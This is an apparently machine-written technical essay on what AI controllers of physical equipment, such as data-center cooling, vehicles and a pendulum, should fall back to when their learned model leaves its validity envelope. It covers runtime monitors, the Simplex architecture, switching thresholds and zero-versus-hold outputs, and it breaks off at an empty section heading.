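# What an AI controller should fall back to when its decision model no longer applies

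## The problem and the four possible answers

An AI controller reads measurements from a piece of equipment and sends it new commands every few seconds or minutes. The equipment can be a grid device, a vehicle, a medical pump or an industrial plant. The controller chooses its commands with a *decision model*, which engineers either trained on data or wrote as a program. Each model has a *validity envelope*, the conditions in which someone has shown that it works. (In automated driving, the envelope is called the operational design domain.) Sooner or later the equipment meets conditions outside the envelope, an *out-of-model condition*, and the model's next command is then little better than a guess. Control then has to pass to a *fallback target*, which can be a state, a command or a person. The four main candidates are the last configuration an operator approved, no action, a state of minimal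 risk, and a human being.

### A cooling controller meets an unfamiliar load

Data center cooling is a convenient example for comparing the four answers because the plant is fairly simple and AI already runs some of it. Servers turn electricity into heat, and chillers produce cold water that carries the heat away. Conventional controls work towards *setpoints*, or target values, such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. In most plants, a set of fixed rules called the Sequence of Operations picks the setpoints and turns machines on and off (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). A learned controller picks the setpoints instead, looking for the combination that uses the least energy.

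Google had such a system running by 2018. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes neural networks that took in readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted the effect of possible actions and sent the best ones to the plant. It reports energy savings of around 30 percent. Luo and colleagues later saved about 9 and 13 percent at two commercial sites. But *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes deep reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods behind many of these controllers, as still at an early stage in production-scale data centers. It also cites industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trust AI decisions fell from 76 percent in 2022 to 58 percent in 2024.

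A fictional data hall has four chillers, each able to remove 3 megawatts of heat. Engineers trained its controller on a year of logs in which the heat load stayed between 4 and 6 megawatts. Such a narrow range is plausible, since Luo and colleagues remark that cooling demand in a Google data center tends to be relatively stable. Stable demand makes cooling easier to control but gives the controller less varied data to learn from. One afternoon a tenant switches on a new cluster and the load climbs to 8 megawatts. Just before the jump, the controller had commanded two chillers and water at 21 °C, a sensible, energy-saving choice for 5 megawatts. A person last approved settings in February, when the shift supervisor signed off on three chillers and water at 17 °C.

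### Nothing is broken

A broken component, such as a stuck temperature sensor, a tripped chiller, or a dropped network link to the controller, is a different kind of problem. Engineers ordinarily detect these faults with a plausibility check on the sensor, a status signal from the chiller, and, for the lost link, a *heartbeat*, a regular signal whose absence indicates to a device that its supervisor is gone. In the fictional hall, all of these checks would correctly show no fault, because the sensors are accurate, the chillers respond to commands, and the software runs on time. The failure is in an assumption the model learned from a year of logs about how much cooling a given setting delivers.

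Automated driving already distinguishes faults from out-of-model conditions. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy, reproduces a definition from the technical specification ISO/TS 14812:2022, under which a fallback begins either when the vehicle violates the limits of its operational design domain or when a failure affects the driving system's performance. Both can happen at once, as when a chiller trips and the model has no data on the plant running without it.

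A fallback that only a fault code can trigger will never start in the fictional hall. But all four chillers are available there, so a fallback can use more equipment than it could after a breakdown.

Learned controllers do carry safety checks of their own, but the checks lean on the same model. The controller that Luo and colleagues built samples about 100,000 possible actions at each step and discards any that it expects to break a limit. Its predictions come from an ensemble, meaning several neural networks that learned from the same data but started from different random weights. For each action the controller takes the ensemble's average prediction μ of some constrained quantity, such as the highest temperature over the coming period. It adds a safety margin, a constant α times the spread σ among the networks, and keeps the action only if

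μ + ασ ≤ u

where u is the limit.

Suppose the fictional hall uses this test with α = 2 and a limit of 27 °C for the air entering the servers. For two chillers at 21 °C, the networks might predict 24 °C with a spread of 0.5 °C. The prediction plus twice the spread is 25 °C, so the action passes. But two chillers can remove only 6 of the 8 megawatts, so the hall will keep heating up, past 27 °C, for as long as the setting stays in force. The spread among networks may well widen on unfamiliar inputs, which would help, but this isn't guaranteed because every network learned from the same logs. Luo and colleagues say they designed the controller to respect such limits "if the prediction model is correct".

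According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), their system also returns the plant to its old Sequence of Operations when every available action looks unsafe. This rule doesn't help when the model wrongly classifies thousands of actions as safe. Catching a confidently wrong model is the job of a *monitor*, the component that decides when to take control away from the decision model and when to give it back.

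### The four targets in the cooling hall

If the monitor has worked correctly, restoring the *last authorized state* would mean returning to the February settings of three chillers and 17 °C. The last authorized state is the latest configuration or command approved by someone entitled to approve it, together with the conditions on which the approval rests. Those conditions matter here because the supervisor who signed the February settings had only ever seen a load of 6 megawatts. Three chillers can remove 9 megawatts, so the settings happen to be enough for a load of 8 but would not be enough for 10.

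A *null action* means that the controller issues no active command. Depending on the equipment, the chillers may then stop, or they may stay at two machines and 21 °C until the servers overheat. Neither outcome is acceptable in this hall, although a null action can be the right choice elsewhere.

A *minimal-risk state* is a stable state that designers choose to reduce harm when the task cannot go on. Here it might mean running all four chillers, making the water as cold as the machines can and, if the temperature still rises, shutting down computing jobs that can wait in an orderly way. This is the most robust setting and the most expensive. It uses more electricity, some tenants may lose work, and somebody has to decide beforehand whose jobs to stop first.

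*Handoff* transfers the decisions to a person, either on site or at a remote desk. An operator may know things that no sensor reports, for instance that the tenant's cluster arrived last week and could be turned down with a phone call. But the chillers need settings while the alarm reaches the operator and the operator works out what is happening. A handoff therefore always includes another fallback, which runs the plant until the operator is ready.

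Real systems combine the targets. Gamble and Gao list an automatic failover to a "neutral state" if the AI violates its safety constraints, on-site rules and heuristics as a backup, and a human override that is always available. They do not define the neutral state, which could be a fixed safe setting or simply the current one. The on-site rules are easier to classify. If the site's engineers approved them, returning to them restores the last authorized state, although that state is a working program rather than a set of numbers. Rules that start another chiller whenever the water gets too warm, for example, would respond to the new load, whereas the February settings would not. But rules also have a validity envelope, and whoever wrote these may not have planned for 8 megawatts either.

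### What "no action" and "last state" can mean

The instruction "on loss of the model, take no action" doesn't specify what a controller's outputs should be. *Cyber resilience of on-board systems and equipment* (2023), a rule for ships' computer systems from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), requires a system to be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state when an attack makes normal operation impossible. Its examples are unpowered, the last-known value, or a fixed value. An engineer could fairly describe either of the first two as doing nothing. In the cooling hall, an unpowered output might stop the chillers, while the last-known value would leave two of them running at 21 °C. A *hold* keeps the last command in force, whether or not anyone approved it.

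In building automation, a null command has a further meaning. BACnet, a communication protocol for building equipment, lets several parties command the same device and ranks their commands on 16 levels. The device follows the highest-ranking level that holds a value, according to OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization*. A controller that sends a literal NULL only withdraws its own command, according to *Command prioritization*, the documentation of the automation manufacturer Beckhoff. The device then follows a lower-ranking command or, if all 16 levels are empty, a preset value called Relinquish_Default, rather than going to zero or holding its last value. Suppose the AI controller in the fictional hall writes its 21 °C at level 10, and an old scheduling program has 18 °C waiting at level 16. A null command from the AI gives 18 °C. Without the schedule, the water goes to the default, which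 may be a number an installer entered years ago and nobody has checked since.

"Return to the last state" has the same weakness. The hall's last commanded state is two chillers at 21 °C, while its last approved state is three at 17 °C. The commanded state is more recent, but it came from the model that has just stopped applying. If the monitor takes a few cycles to react, the controller may even have chosen that state after the load began to climb.

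BACnet's priority levels partly distinguish an operator's settings from the AI's. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* assigns level 8 to the manual operator, so a value there normally comes from a person. But level 8 can't also store a fallback, because a value there overrides the AI's commands at level 10 until the operator clears it. Clearing it removes it from the priority levels entirely, so the approved settings have to be stored elsewhere.

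It can also be unclear which commands count as approved. Google's operators set safety limits and let the AI choose within them. If the supervisor in the fictional hall had approved a range, say 16 to 22 °C, for loads of up to 6 megawatts, then 21 °C would be an approved command only within that load limit. If the limit were ignored, holding 21 °C would look like a return to the last authorized state, and the same reasoning could justify nearly any command the AI happened to send last.

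### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

Government advice on this problem is recent and quite general. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Building management systems are among the examples, so a cooling plant counts.

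It asks operators to have failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-supported process to "traditional automation or manual" control. It also asks them to set thresholds for switching to non-AI systems, such as minimum levels of performance or safety for the AI's outputs. They should establish and maintain "a known good state or thresholds for safe behavior" so that they know when to carry out maintenance or restore from a backup. They should also plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and include this in their safety and incident procedures.

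This guidance is sound, but the supervisor of the cooling hall would still not know what to do. Traditional automation and manual control are different fallbacks with different weaknesses, and the guidance does not specify when to prefer each. A "known good" configuration may also have worked well for months without anyone having approved it. The alternative offered, thresholds for safe behavior, can show that the plant should leave its present state but not which state it should move to.

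Older US standards leave the same gap. *Fail to Known State*, a glossary entry from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a failing system go to a "pre-determined state" and adds that a known safe state helps to prevent injury and destruction. The corresponding security control, SC-24, as CSF Tools' *SC* reproduces it, contains a bracketed blank for an "organization-defined known system state". The blank is reasonable because each infrastructure sector has its own safety states and procedures, as CISA and its partners point out, and no single answer could suit both a dam and a data hall. But an organization still needs a method for filling in the blank, and none of these texts provides one.

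The guidance also doesn't explain how to keep a known good state current. It uses the word "maintain" but doesn't specify who should review the state, how often, or after what kind of change. The omission is odd because the same document warns of model drift. It notes that AI models may lose accuracy on data unlike their training data, and that changes to a production process can affect their performance. Such changes can also make a stored configuration obsolete. The tenant's new cluster took the hall's decision model outside its envelope, and it also changed the conditions under which the supervisor had approved three chillers at 17 °C.

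## Deciding when to leave the model and when to return to it

A monitor can enforce only written limits on quantities that the plant measures. For the fictional cooling hall, someone has to turn "trained on a year of logs" into conditions that a program can check every few minutes.

### Writing the envelope down

The engineers can read the first condition, a heat load between 4 and 6 megawatts, from the logs. The model also depends on conditions that are harder to identify because they never changed during that year, so nobody noticed them. For example, all four chillers worked, and nobody moved the server racks.

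In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend writing such conditions as a contract. The contract lists the assumptions under which a component should work, including sensor quality, maximum delay and the operational design domain, and the properties its outputs should then have, such as their permitted range and response time. When an assumption fails, the component should report an "unknown" or "degraded" status rather than pass on an ordinary-looking number. A monitor can detect the failure only if the system exposes the relevant quantity, so it cannot check a limit on outdoor humidity in a plant without a humidity sensor.

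A list of conditions still needs evidence behind it. In *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) argue for several small models in place of one large one. Each would have a declared domain, a record of its training and validation data, and an error limit that it met on data held out of training. They want more than the name of an operating regime, such as "summer operation". A colleague should be able to check the claim, as with "4 to 6 megawatts, with errors below 0.5 °C on held-out days". This is a position paper, and they leave testing the whole design to later work.

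### What a monitor can watch

*Input ranges* are the easiest to check. In the hall, a range check on the load triggers as soon as the load passes 6 megawatts, before the air has warmed. But it misses unfamiliar combinations. A load of 5.8 megawatts and an outdoor temperature of 35 °C may each lie within the logged range even if the two never occurred together. It also misses anything that isn't on the list of inputs to check. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore recommends monitoring the context, the flow of data, and the model's timing and outputs as well as the sensors.

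Out-of-distribution detectors handle combinations by scoring how far the whole input lies from the training data. Their results so far are modest. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested how well five of them identified failures of π0.5, a robot control model, using balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rates on failures and on successes. The detectors scored 0.54 to 0.64 on tasks they had seen and 0.55 to 0.70 on new ones, while random guessing would score 0.5. Part of the problem is probably that the detectors measure unfamiliarity, which is not the same as failure. π0.5 succeeded in only 40 percent of attempts, so many of its failures may well have occurred in familiar situations.

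*Prediction error*, or the residual, is the gap between the model's prediction and the later sensor measurement. If the hall's model predicts 24 °C and the air reaches 25.5 °C, the monitor has direct evidence against the model, but only after the hall has warmed. The evidence is also ambiguous, since a faulty sensor or a passing disturbance can produce the same gap. Spotorno and colleagues therefore combine the size of the residual with its persistence, which delays detection. With a reading every five minutes, waiting for three bad readings in a row adds ten minutes.

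Some monitors try to save that time by checking whether the *predicted* next state looks unfamiliar. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) describes how this can fail. A model whose predictions barely depend on the command will predict a familiar next state even for a command that never appeared in training, so the monitor raises no alarm despite large prediction errors. The hall's model could easily have this defect if it learned mainly that the air stays near 24 °C. Training the model to remain responsive to commands, as the paper proposes, improved detection on several vision-based tasks but doesn't guarantee accurate predictions under every kind of change.

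More elaborate statistics may not improve detection. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether comparing a model's forward and backward predictions would reveal unfamiliar behavior. The forward-only version had higher precision and recall and detected the behavior sooner.

*Disagreement between models* has the weakness already described for Luo and colleagues' ensemble. *Missing or late data* are much easier to detect, with little more than a clock, but checking for them would not have helped in the cooling hall, where every reading arrived on time.

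Apart from the clock, each of these signals needs an alarm threshold. Suppose the hall's residual R exceeds u = 0.5 °C on 1 percent of ordinary readings. Spotorno and colleagues describe the rarer, larger values with a standard formula for the tail of a distribution:

P(R > τ | R > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(τ − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here τ is the alarm threshold, and engineers fit σ and ξ to the data. With σ = 0.3 °C, ξ = 0.1 and an alarm at 1.7 °C, the result is 1.4^(−10), or about 3.5 percent. About one ordinary reading in 2,900 then causes a false alarm, or one every ten days at 288 readings a day. Spotorno and colleagues call such a threshold a fitted operating point rather than a guarantee. Large residuals may cluster on hot afternoons, for instance, and the fit uses only data from inside the envelope.

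### The Simplex architecture

All of these signals are used to judge the decision model. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, instead checks whether a simpler controller could still rescue the system. A monitor switches between a high-performance controller that nobody has verified and a simple controller whose behavior engineers can analyze.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built one for a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven arm has to keep upright. It works as follows:

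1. Before operation, the engineers design the simple controller with standard methods and estimate the set of states from which it can bring the rod back upright.
2. They reduce each state x, which consists of two angles and two speeds, to a single instability index, xᵀPx. The matrix P describes the shape of the estimated set, and an index below 1 means that the state lies inside it.
3. In operation, a neural network drives the motor. Every 2 milliseconds the monitor computes the index and checks that the network's latest command has arrived on time.
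4. If the index reaches 1 or the commands stop arriving on time, the monitor switches the motor to the simple controller.
5. The simple controller steadies the rod. Once the index falls below 0.1, the network takes over again.

The index doesn't depend on the network's inputs or its confidence, so it can still reveal danger when the network is confidently wrong. In the cooling hall, a monitor of this kind would compare the load and the air temperature with what four chillers can handle, without using the ensemble's spread.

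The set in step 1 is the *recoverable region*, which contains all the states from which the simple controller can bring the system to a stable condition without breaking a safety limit. Control engineers call it a safe region of attraction. They can seldom calculate it exactly, so they estimate it. The monitor switches too late if the estimate is too large, and leaves the better controller earlier than necessary if it is too small.

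Nesti and colleagues chose a cautious estimate of the region of recoverable states. They varied the parameters of their pendulum model by 5 percent, sampled the edge of the region, and found no state that they had wrongly counted as recoverable. Strictly, the monitor should also test the next state, because one bad command could carry the rod out of the region before the following check. They left this test out because computing time was short and the problem never arose in their experiments, but those reasons would not justify leaving it out in an industrial plant.

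Zheng and colleagues also describe shielding, in which the safety mechanism rejects or modifies single commands but leaves the learned controller in charge. They reserve the full switch for cases where the assumptions behind the controller have failed, as in the hall.

### How early the switch must come

Consider a car whose simple controller can only brake to a stop in its lane. The car travels at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h). Detection and switching take t = 0.6 s, and the brakes then slow the car at a = 4 m/s². The distance it needs is

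vt + v²/2a = 20 × 0.6 + 20²/(2 × 4) = 12 + 50 = 62 m

The car needs 50 m to stop once the brakes act, so a monitor that fires when the obstacle is 50 m away fires too late. The car travels 12 m before braking starts, has 38 m left, and hits the obstacle at about 9.8 m/s (35 km/h).

The recoverable region here contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves enough room to stop. Stronger brakes enlarge it. At 8 m/s² the car needs only 37 m, so the learned controller can keep control for another 25 m. A slippery road that halves the braking to 2 m/s² shrinks the region, because the car then needs 112 m. The ice that puts the car outside the learned controller's model also weakens the backup, so a monitor still set for dry asphalt will switch 50 m too late.

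If the sensors can't guarantee detection beyond 50 m, the car can drive no faster than about 17.7 m/s with the original brakes. Perception Simplex, an earlier design that *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) extends, sets its maximum speed this way. Its laser-based detector is certain to find an obstacle at distance x only if the obstacle is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The safety guarantee holds only at speeds from which the car can stop within the distance at which detection is guaranteed.

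By the same arithmetic, air temperature is a poor trigger in the cooling hall. Suppose the air warms by 0.5 °C a minute when two chillers face 8 megawatts, and a standby chiller takes four minutes to start. The air warms by 2 °C in that time, so the controller has to switch by 25 °C to stay under the 27 °C limit. But the monitor takes a reading only every five minutes, so its latest reading could be almost 2.5 °C too low. The threshold would have to be 22.5 °C, which is below the hall's normal 24 °C, so the alarm would sound constantly. The monitor has to read the temperature more often or, better, track the load, which changes first.

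### Making the recoverable region larger

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarged the region for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of its path. They calculated the region in advance for many narrow ranges of path curvature. During the drive, the monitor uses only the ranges the robot is about to meet, so the robot doesn't have to satisfy the limits for a hairpin on a gentle bend. They also gave the robot two backup controllers, one that can recover from more situations and one that usually recovers faster. The learned controller keeps control as long as either backup could still recover the robot.

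The simulation inverted the steering command for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per arrangement. The monitor switched at an average of 0.406 m from the path with backup A alone and 0.392 m with backup B alone. With both available, it could switch later, at 0.439 m, about 8 percent farther out than with A alone. The robot never strayed more than 1 m from the path.

In these simulations the monitor looked only one control step (0.05 s) ahead, which was far too little on the physical robot. The table totals the results on circular tracks of three curvatures.

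| Look-ahead | Backup A: violations / interventions | Backup B: violations / interventions | Both: violations / interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 10 / 16 | 9 / 20 | 8 / 12 |
| 0.25 s | 13 / 24 | 14 / 18 | 9 / 16 |
| 0.5 s | 0 / 41 | 0 / 45 | 3 / 43 |
| 0.75 s | 0 / 25 | 0 / 21 | 0 / 24 |

With the shortest look-ahead, the robot strayed as far as 11.4 m. Jäger and colleagues attribute the difference to physical effects missing from their equations, and they mention wheel slip and slow actuators as possible additions to the model. The recoverable region is therefore computed from a model that is itself valid only under certain conditions. A longer look-ahead compensates by making the monitor switch earlier, which loses some of the benefit of the larger region. At 0.5 s, the arrangement with two backups was also the only one to break the limit, when the monitor changed directly to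 backup B during a recovery. I think the 8 percent is a promising result from simulation.

The system did work with a real learned controller. In three runs on an urban test track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 s, the monitor interrupted a neural network about once per run, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path. The computation took 0.03 ms on average and 4.1 ms at worst, a small part of the 50 ms control cycle.

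### False alarms and missed ones

Engineers who protect power grids have dealt with this trade-off for decades. A protective relay measures current and voltage and trips a circuit breaker when it detects a fault. *Hierarchically Coordinated Protection* (Tasdighi and Kezunovic, 2018) defines two properties that a relay should have. *Dependability* means that the relay operates correctly when there is a fault in its zone (no missed alarms), and *security* means that it does not operate wrongly when the fault is elsewhere or there is none (no false alarms).

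In power grid protection, false alarms are more common than missed alarms, but missed alarms do more damage. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*, a study of North American grid data, found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category of reported errors. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026), which covers the western North American grid, lists 53 protection errors against 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3 percent. Only six of the 53 were failed or slow trips during a fault, which WECC rates as more severe because the fault lasts longer and more distant equipment has to clear it.

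The causes of these errors are relevant to anyone who sets thresholds for an AI monitor. Incorrect settings caused 17 of WECC's 53 errors, and failed relays caused 11. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), which covers another grid region, attributes 39 percent of errors over five years to human performance, such as incorrect settings and wiring left wrong after maintenance. One such mistake in 2024 stopped a generator from tripping during a fault, which could have damaged it.

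Adding detectors doesn't remove the trade-off between missed problems and false alarms. Suppose two independent detectors each miss 10 percent of real problems and raise a false alarm in 2 percent of normal cases. If either can trigger the fallback, the pair misses only 1 percent of problems, but false alarms rise to almost 4 percent. If both are needed to trigger it, false alarms nearly vanish, but the pair misses 19 percent. Tasdighi and Kezunovic note the same effect in relays, where redundancy helps dependability but may harm security. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports it for a robot closing a box. A detector that looked for inconsistent movements caught 99 percent of erratic failures. Adding a vision-language model that judged the scene from images raised this to 100 percent, but also raised false alarms to 13 percent.

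Whether that last percentage point is worth having depends on costs. If p is the probability that the model no longer applies, switching is worthwhile when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

where C_false is the cost of an unnecessary switch and C_missed the cost of failing to switch when necessary. In the hall, running all four chillers for an afternoon might waste $200 of electricity, while overheated servers might cost $100,000. The monitor should then switch at a probability of just 0.2 percent. The threshold would be much higher for a car on a highway, where a needless emergency stop is itself dangerous. A cheap, harmless fallback therefore allows a much more sensitive monitor.

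The formula doesn't account for how false alarms change operators' behavior over time. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* warns that false alarms can train operators to disregard alerts, so a monitor with too little security may lose dependability too, at least where a person has to respond. Some designers accept a narrower safety margin for practical reasons. Nesti and colleagues also tested a small rover in a corridor about 2 m wide, and kept its side safety zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops. They could do this because the rover's network never commanded more than 1 m/s in normal operation.

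Better information can improve both sides of the trade-off. Perception Simplex brakes to a stop for any nearby obstacle that the learned system has missed, even one in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues tried to improve on this by letting the safety monitor use the learned system's lane detection. Their version still brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane but only releases the throttle for those in an adjacent lane. In ten simulated runs past an obstacle in the next lane, the share of completed routes rose from 0.1 to 0.7, with no collisions.

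Safety engineers normally forbid a monitor from relying on the system it supervises, because it can inherit that system's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if the borrowed function and the supervised one don't feed into each other. The proof covers only faults in obstacle detection. If lane detection fails at the same time, their design is riskier than the original. This exception matters in out-of-model conditions because lane and obstacle detection use the same sensors, and heavy snow could make both fail at once. The study also assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors.

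Bansal and colleagues also tried letting the learned system replan before overriding it. The monitor sends the system the constraint that its plan would violate, and overrides it only if the new plan is unsafe too. In a separate simulator, 29 of 39 runs finished the route this way without an emergency stop. Replanning worked when the planner changed lanes early enough, so it requires some spare time before the vehicle reaches the edge of the recoverable region.

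### Returning control to the model

Suppose the monitor in the cooling hall detects 8 megawatts and starts all four chillers, and half an hour later the air is back at 23 °C. The temperature is normal only because the fallback is running. If the return rule depends only on temperature, the AI gets control back and commands two chillers at 21 °C, and the hall heats up again.

The pendulum doesn't have this problem because its disturbance was a push that ended at once. After an out-of-model condition, the return rule has to check the envelope as well as the plant's state. In the hall, the load would have to be back in the range the model covers.

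The system should also be back within the model's range by a clear margin before the AI regains control. If the monitor used 6 megawatts as the limit in both directions, a load wavering between 5.9 and 6.1 would switch the chillers back and forth repeatedly. Separate thresholds, which engineers call hysteresis, prevent this. The AI loses control above 6 megawatts and regains it only below 5.5. The pendulum's thresholds of 1 and 0.1 are an extreme case. Jäger and colleagues found that the exact margin made no systematic difference for their robot, probably because the region for returning to the model already lay well inside the boundary for leaving it.

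*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves, for the kind of system it studies, that a gap between thresholds guarantees a minimum time between switches. For example, if the load can change by at most 0.1 megawatts a minute, it needs at least five minutes to cross a 0.5-megawatt gap. But a tenant can switch on a cluster in seconds, so the hall also needs a timer to enforce the minimum.

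Such a timer enforces a *minimum dwell time*, during which the same controller stays in charge. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) gives a condition for its length τ in control steps:

τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

A controller that has just taken over may let a deviation grow by up to a factor of κ before shrinking it, multiplying it by ρ at each step. The dwell time must be long enough for the shrinking to outweigh the growth. With κ = 4 and ρ = 0.8, that takes more than 6.2 steps, so the controller must stay in control for seven, or 35 minutes in a plant with five-minute steps.

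Copying the rule into a safety monitor would cause a problem because the timer in that paper applies to every switch, including the switch away from the AI. *Quenched Amplification and Tail Shaping in Networked Systems with Memory* (2026), which combines dwell time with separate thresholds, also applies its timer to every switch. If the hall's AI regained control at noon and the load jumped at 12:05, such a timer would keep the AI in charge until 12:35. In a fallback system, the timer should delay only the return to the AI.

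The controller also needs a limit on how often it returns to its model. *AURORA* (2025), a system that diagnoses and redesigns its own controllers, refers a problem to a higher-level agent if two attempts fail to correct it. The hall could similarly block any further automatic return after a second fallback on the same day.

At that point a person has to decide. Nesti and colleagues' rover sensibly requires this only in its innermost safety zone, where the rover stops and a human operator has to acknowledge the stop before the neural network can drive again. In the two outer zones, the simple controller only limits the speed, and the limit ends automatically when the obstacle is no longer close.

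Operators can also return equipment to service too quickly. ReliabilityFirst warns that, under pressure to restore power, they tend to re-energize equipment soon after a protection event without a thorough diagnosis, which can cause the same error again. It considers errors with no known cause especially likely to recur. Automatic return to the model therefore makes sense when the monitor can measure the cause and detect that it has gone, as with a load that rises for an hour and falls again. If the cause is unknown, a person should look for it before anyone re-enables the AI.

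The tenant's cluster may also be permanent, in which case the load will never fall below 5.5 megawatts and no automatic rule will return control to the model. The engineers then have to retrain the model on data from the new load. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* notes that the detector and the safety case, including the operational design domain, may need updating along with the model. This could take months, during which the hall would run on a fallback that its designers may have planned to use for only an afternoon.

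## Doing nothing: when a null action is safe

A null action is the easiest fallback to build because it needs no stored settings, no backup controller and no person on call. It is safe only if the equipment stays within its limits by itself for as long as the controller issues no commands, which may be seconds or months. That can depend on whether the controller's output drops to zero or stays at its last value. Control engineers have compared these two options for a related problem, in which a network sometimes loses commands on their way to the equipment.

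### Zero or hold when commands go missing

Schenato, in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?* (2009), found that neither option is always better. In the simplest case, a single number x measures how far the equipment is from its target, and

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k)

where u(k) is the command in force at step k. With a = 1.2, a deviation that nobody corrects grows by 20 percent per step, so the equipment is unstable. The network loses each command with probability ν, independently of the others. The total cost adds up x² over all steps, plus a charge U·u² for control effort. The controller always commands a fixed multiple of x, and Schenato derives the best multiple for each option.

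Suppose that x starts at 1, the network loses half of the commands, and control effort costs nothing. If a missing command counts as zero, the best command is −1.2x, which brings x to zero in one step whenever it gets through. Until then, x² grows by a factor of 1.44 per step, while the probability that no command has yet arrived halves. The expected cost is

1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + … = 1/(1 − 0.72) = 1/0.28 ≈ 3.57

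A controller that relies on holding cannot use such a strong command. If −1.2 arrives and brings x from 1 to 0, and the network then loses the next command, the equipment repeats −1.2 and pushes x to −1.2, farther from the target than where it began. The best multiple is therefore much gentler, −0.375x, and the correction takes longer. The expected cost is

(1 − ν²a²)/(1 − νa²)² = 0.64/0.0784 ≈ 8.16

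or more than twice as much.

The result can reverse when control effort is heavily penalized. The table gives the optimal costs that follow from Schenato's equations with a = 1.2, with no penalty on effort (U = 0) and with a heavy one (U = 10).

| Commands lost | Free effort: zero / hold | Costly effort: zero / hold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.17 / 1.35 | 7.81 / 7.42 |
| 50% | 3.57 / 8.16 | 20.99 / 18.26 |
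| 65% | 15.6 / 95.6 | 86.2 / 148.4 |

When control effort is heavily penalized, the best commands are small and change little from one step to the next, so the previous command is a good substitute for a missing one. Holding the previous command then works better than the null action at moderate loss rates. At a 65 percent loss rate, the network often loses several commands in a row, and repeating an old command for that long causes overshoot again.

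Both options fail at the same loss rate, 1/a², or about 69 percent for this equipment. Above that rate, no command proportional to x keeps the expected cost finite. A controller that stops for good has a loss rate of 100 percent. With a zero output, the deviation then grows about sixfold in ten steps. Holding the last output moves the balance point from zero to x = −5u, where the command exactly cancels the drift, but any distance from that point still grows by 20 percent per step.

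An out-of-model condition is closer to this extreme than to a bad network, where commands usually resume within a few steps and come from a controller that still works. A monitor may keep the AI from controlling the equipment for hours. The pendulum that Nesti and colleagues used would have fallen long before then, so unstable equipment needs an active fallback.

Schenato mentions another remedy for lost commands, in which each message contains a series of future commands and the equipment works through them if the next message doesn't arrive. This is a sensible protection against a poor connection, but it doesn't help outside the validity envelope, because the stored commands are predictions from the model that no longer applies.

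### When the disturbance changes

Stable equipment is more forgiving, but zero and hold can still leave it in very different places. Take an invented plant that follows

x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) + u + d

where d is a constant outside disturbance, such as heat flowing into a room. Without any input, a deviation shrinks by a fifth at each step. The controller has learned to cancel the disturbance with u = −d, so x sits at zero. Then the disturbance changes to d′ and the monitor takes the controller out of service.

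If the output stays at −d, x settles where x = 0.8x − d + d′, which gives x = 5(d′ − d). If the output drops to zero, x settles at 5d′. For a positive d, holding ends closer to the target only if

|d′ − d| < |d′|, which means d′ > d/2

If the disturbance rises from d = 2 to d′ = 3, holding the command leaves a deviation of 5 and zeroing it leaves 15. If the disturbance instead falls to 0.5, holding leaves −7.5 and zeroing leaves 2.5, because the held command is still offsetting a disturbance that has mostly gone away.

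An engineer can use this rule without knowing exactly what the new disturbance will be. Holding is better if the disturbance usually drifts by a modest fraction, and zero is safer if it can vanish or change direction. But the rule gives equal weight to deviations in both directions, when one is usually worse. A data hall that is 3 °C too cold wastes electricity, while one that is 3 °C too warm may damage servers, so its operators might reasonably hold the cooling even when they expect the load to fall by more than half.

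The fictional cooling hall also lacks the factor of 0.8, so its air would not settle at a new temperature. Keeping two chillers running leaves 2 megawatts of excess heat, which would warm the air by 0.5 °C a minute, as before. Stopping the chillers leaves all 8 megawatts, which would warm it about four times as fast. Starting from 24 °C, the hall would reach its 27 °C limit after six minutes with a hold and after a minute and a half with a zero output. Holding is clearly better, but it allows only four and a half more minutes to start something else.

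The same problem affects anything that stores energy or material. A pump that fills a tank at the right rate for the afternoon will overflow it at night if the command doesn't change, and switching the pump off will eventually drain the tank. For such equipment, a null action should have a time limit, calculated from how full the store is when the controller stops.

### When many devices stop at once

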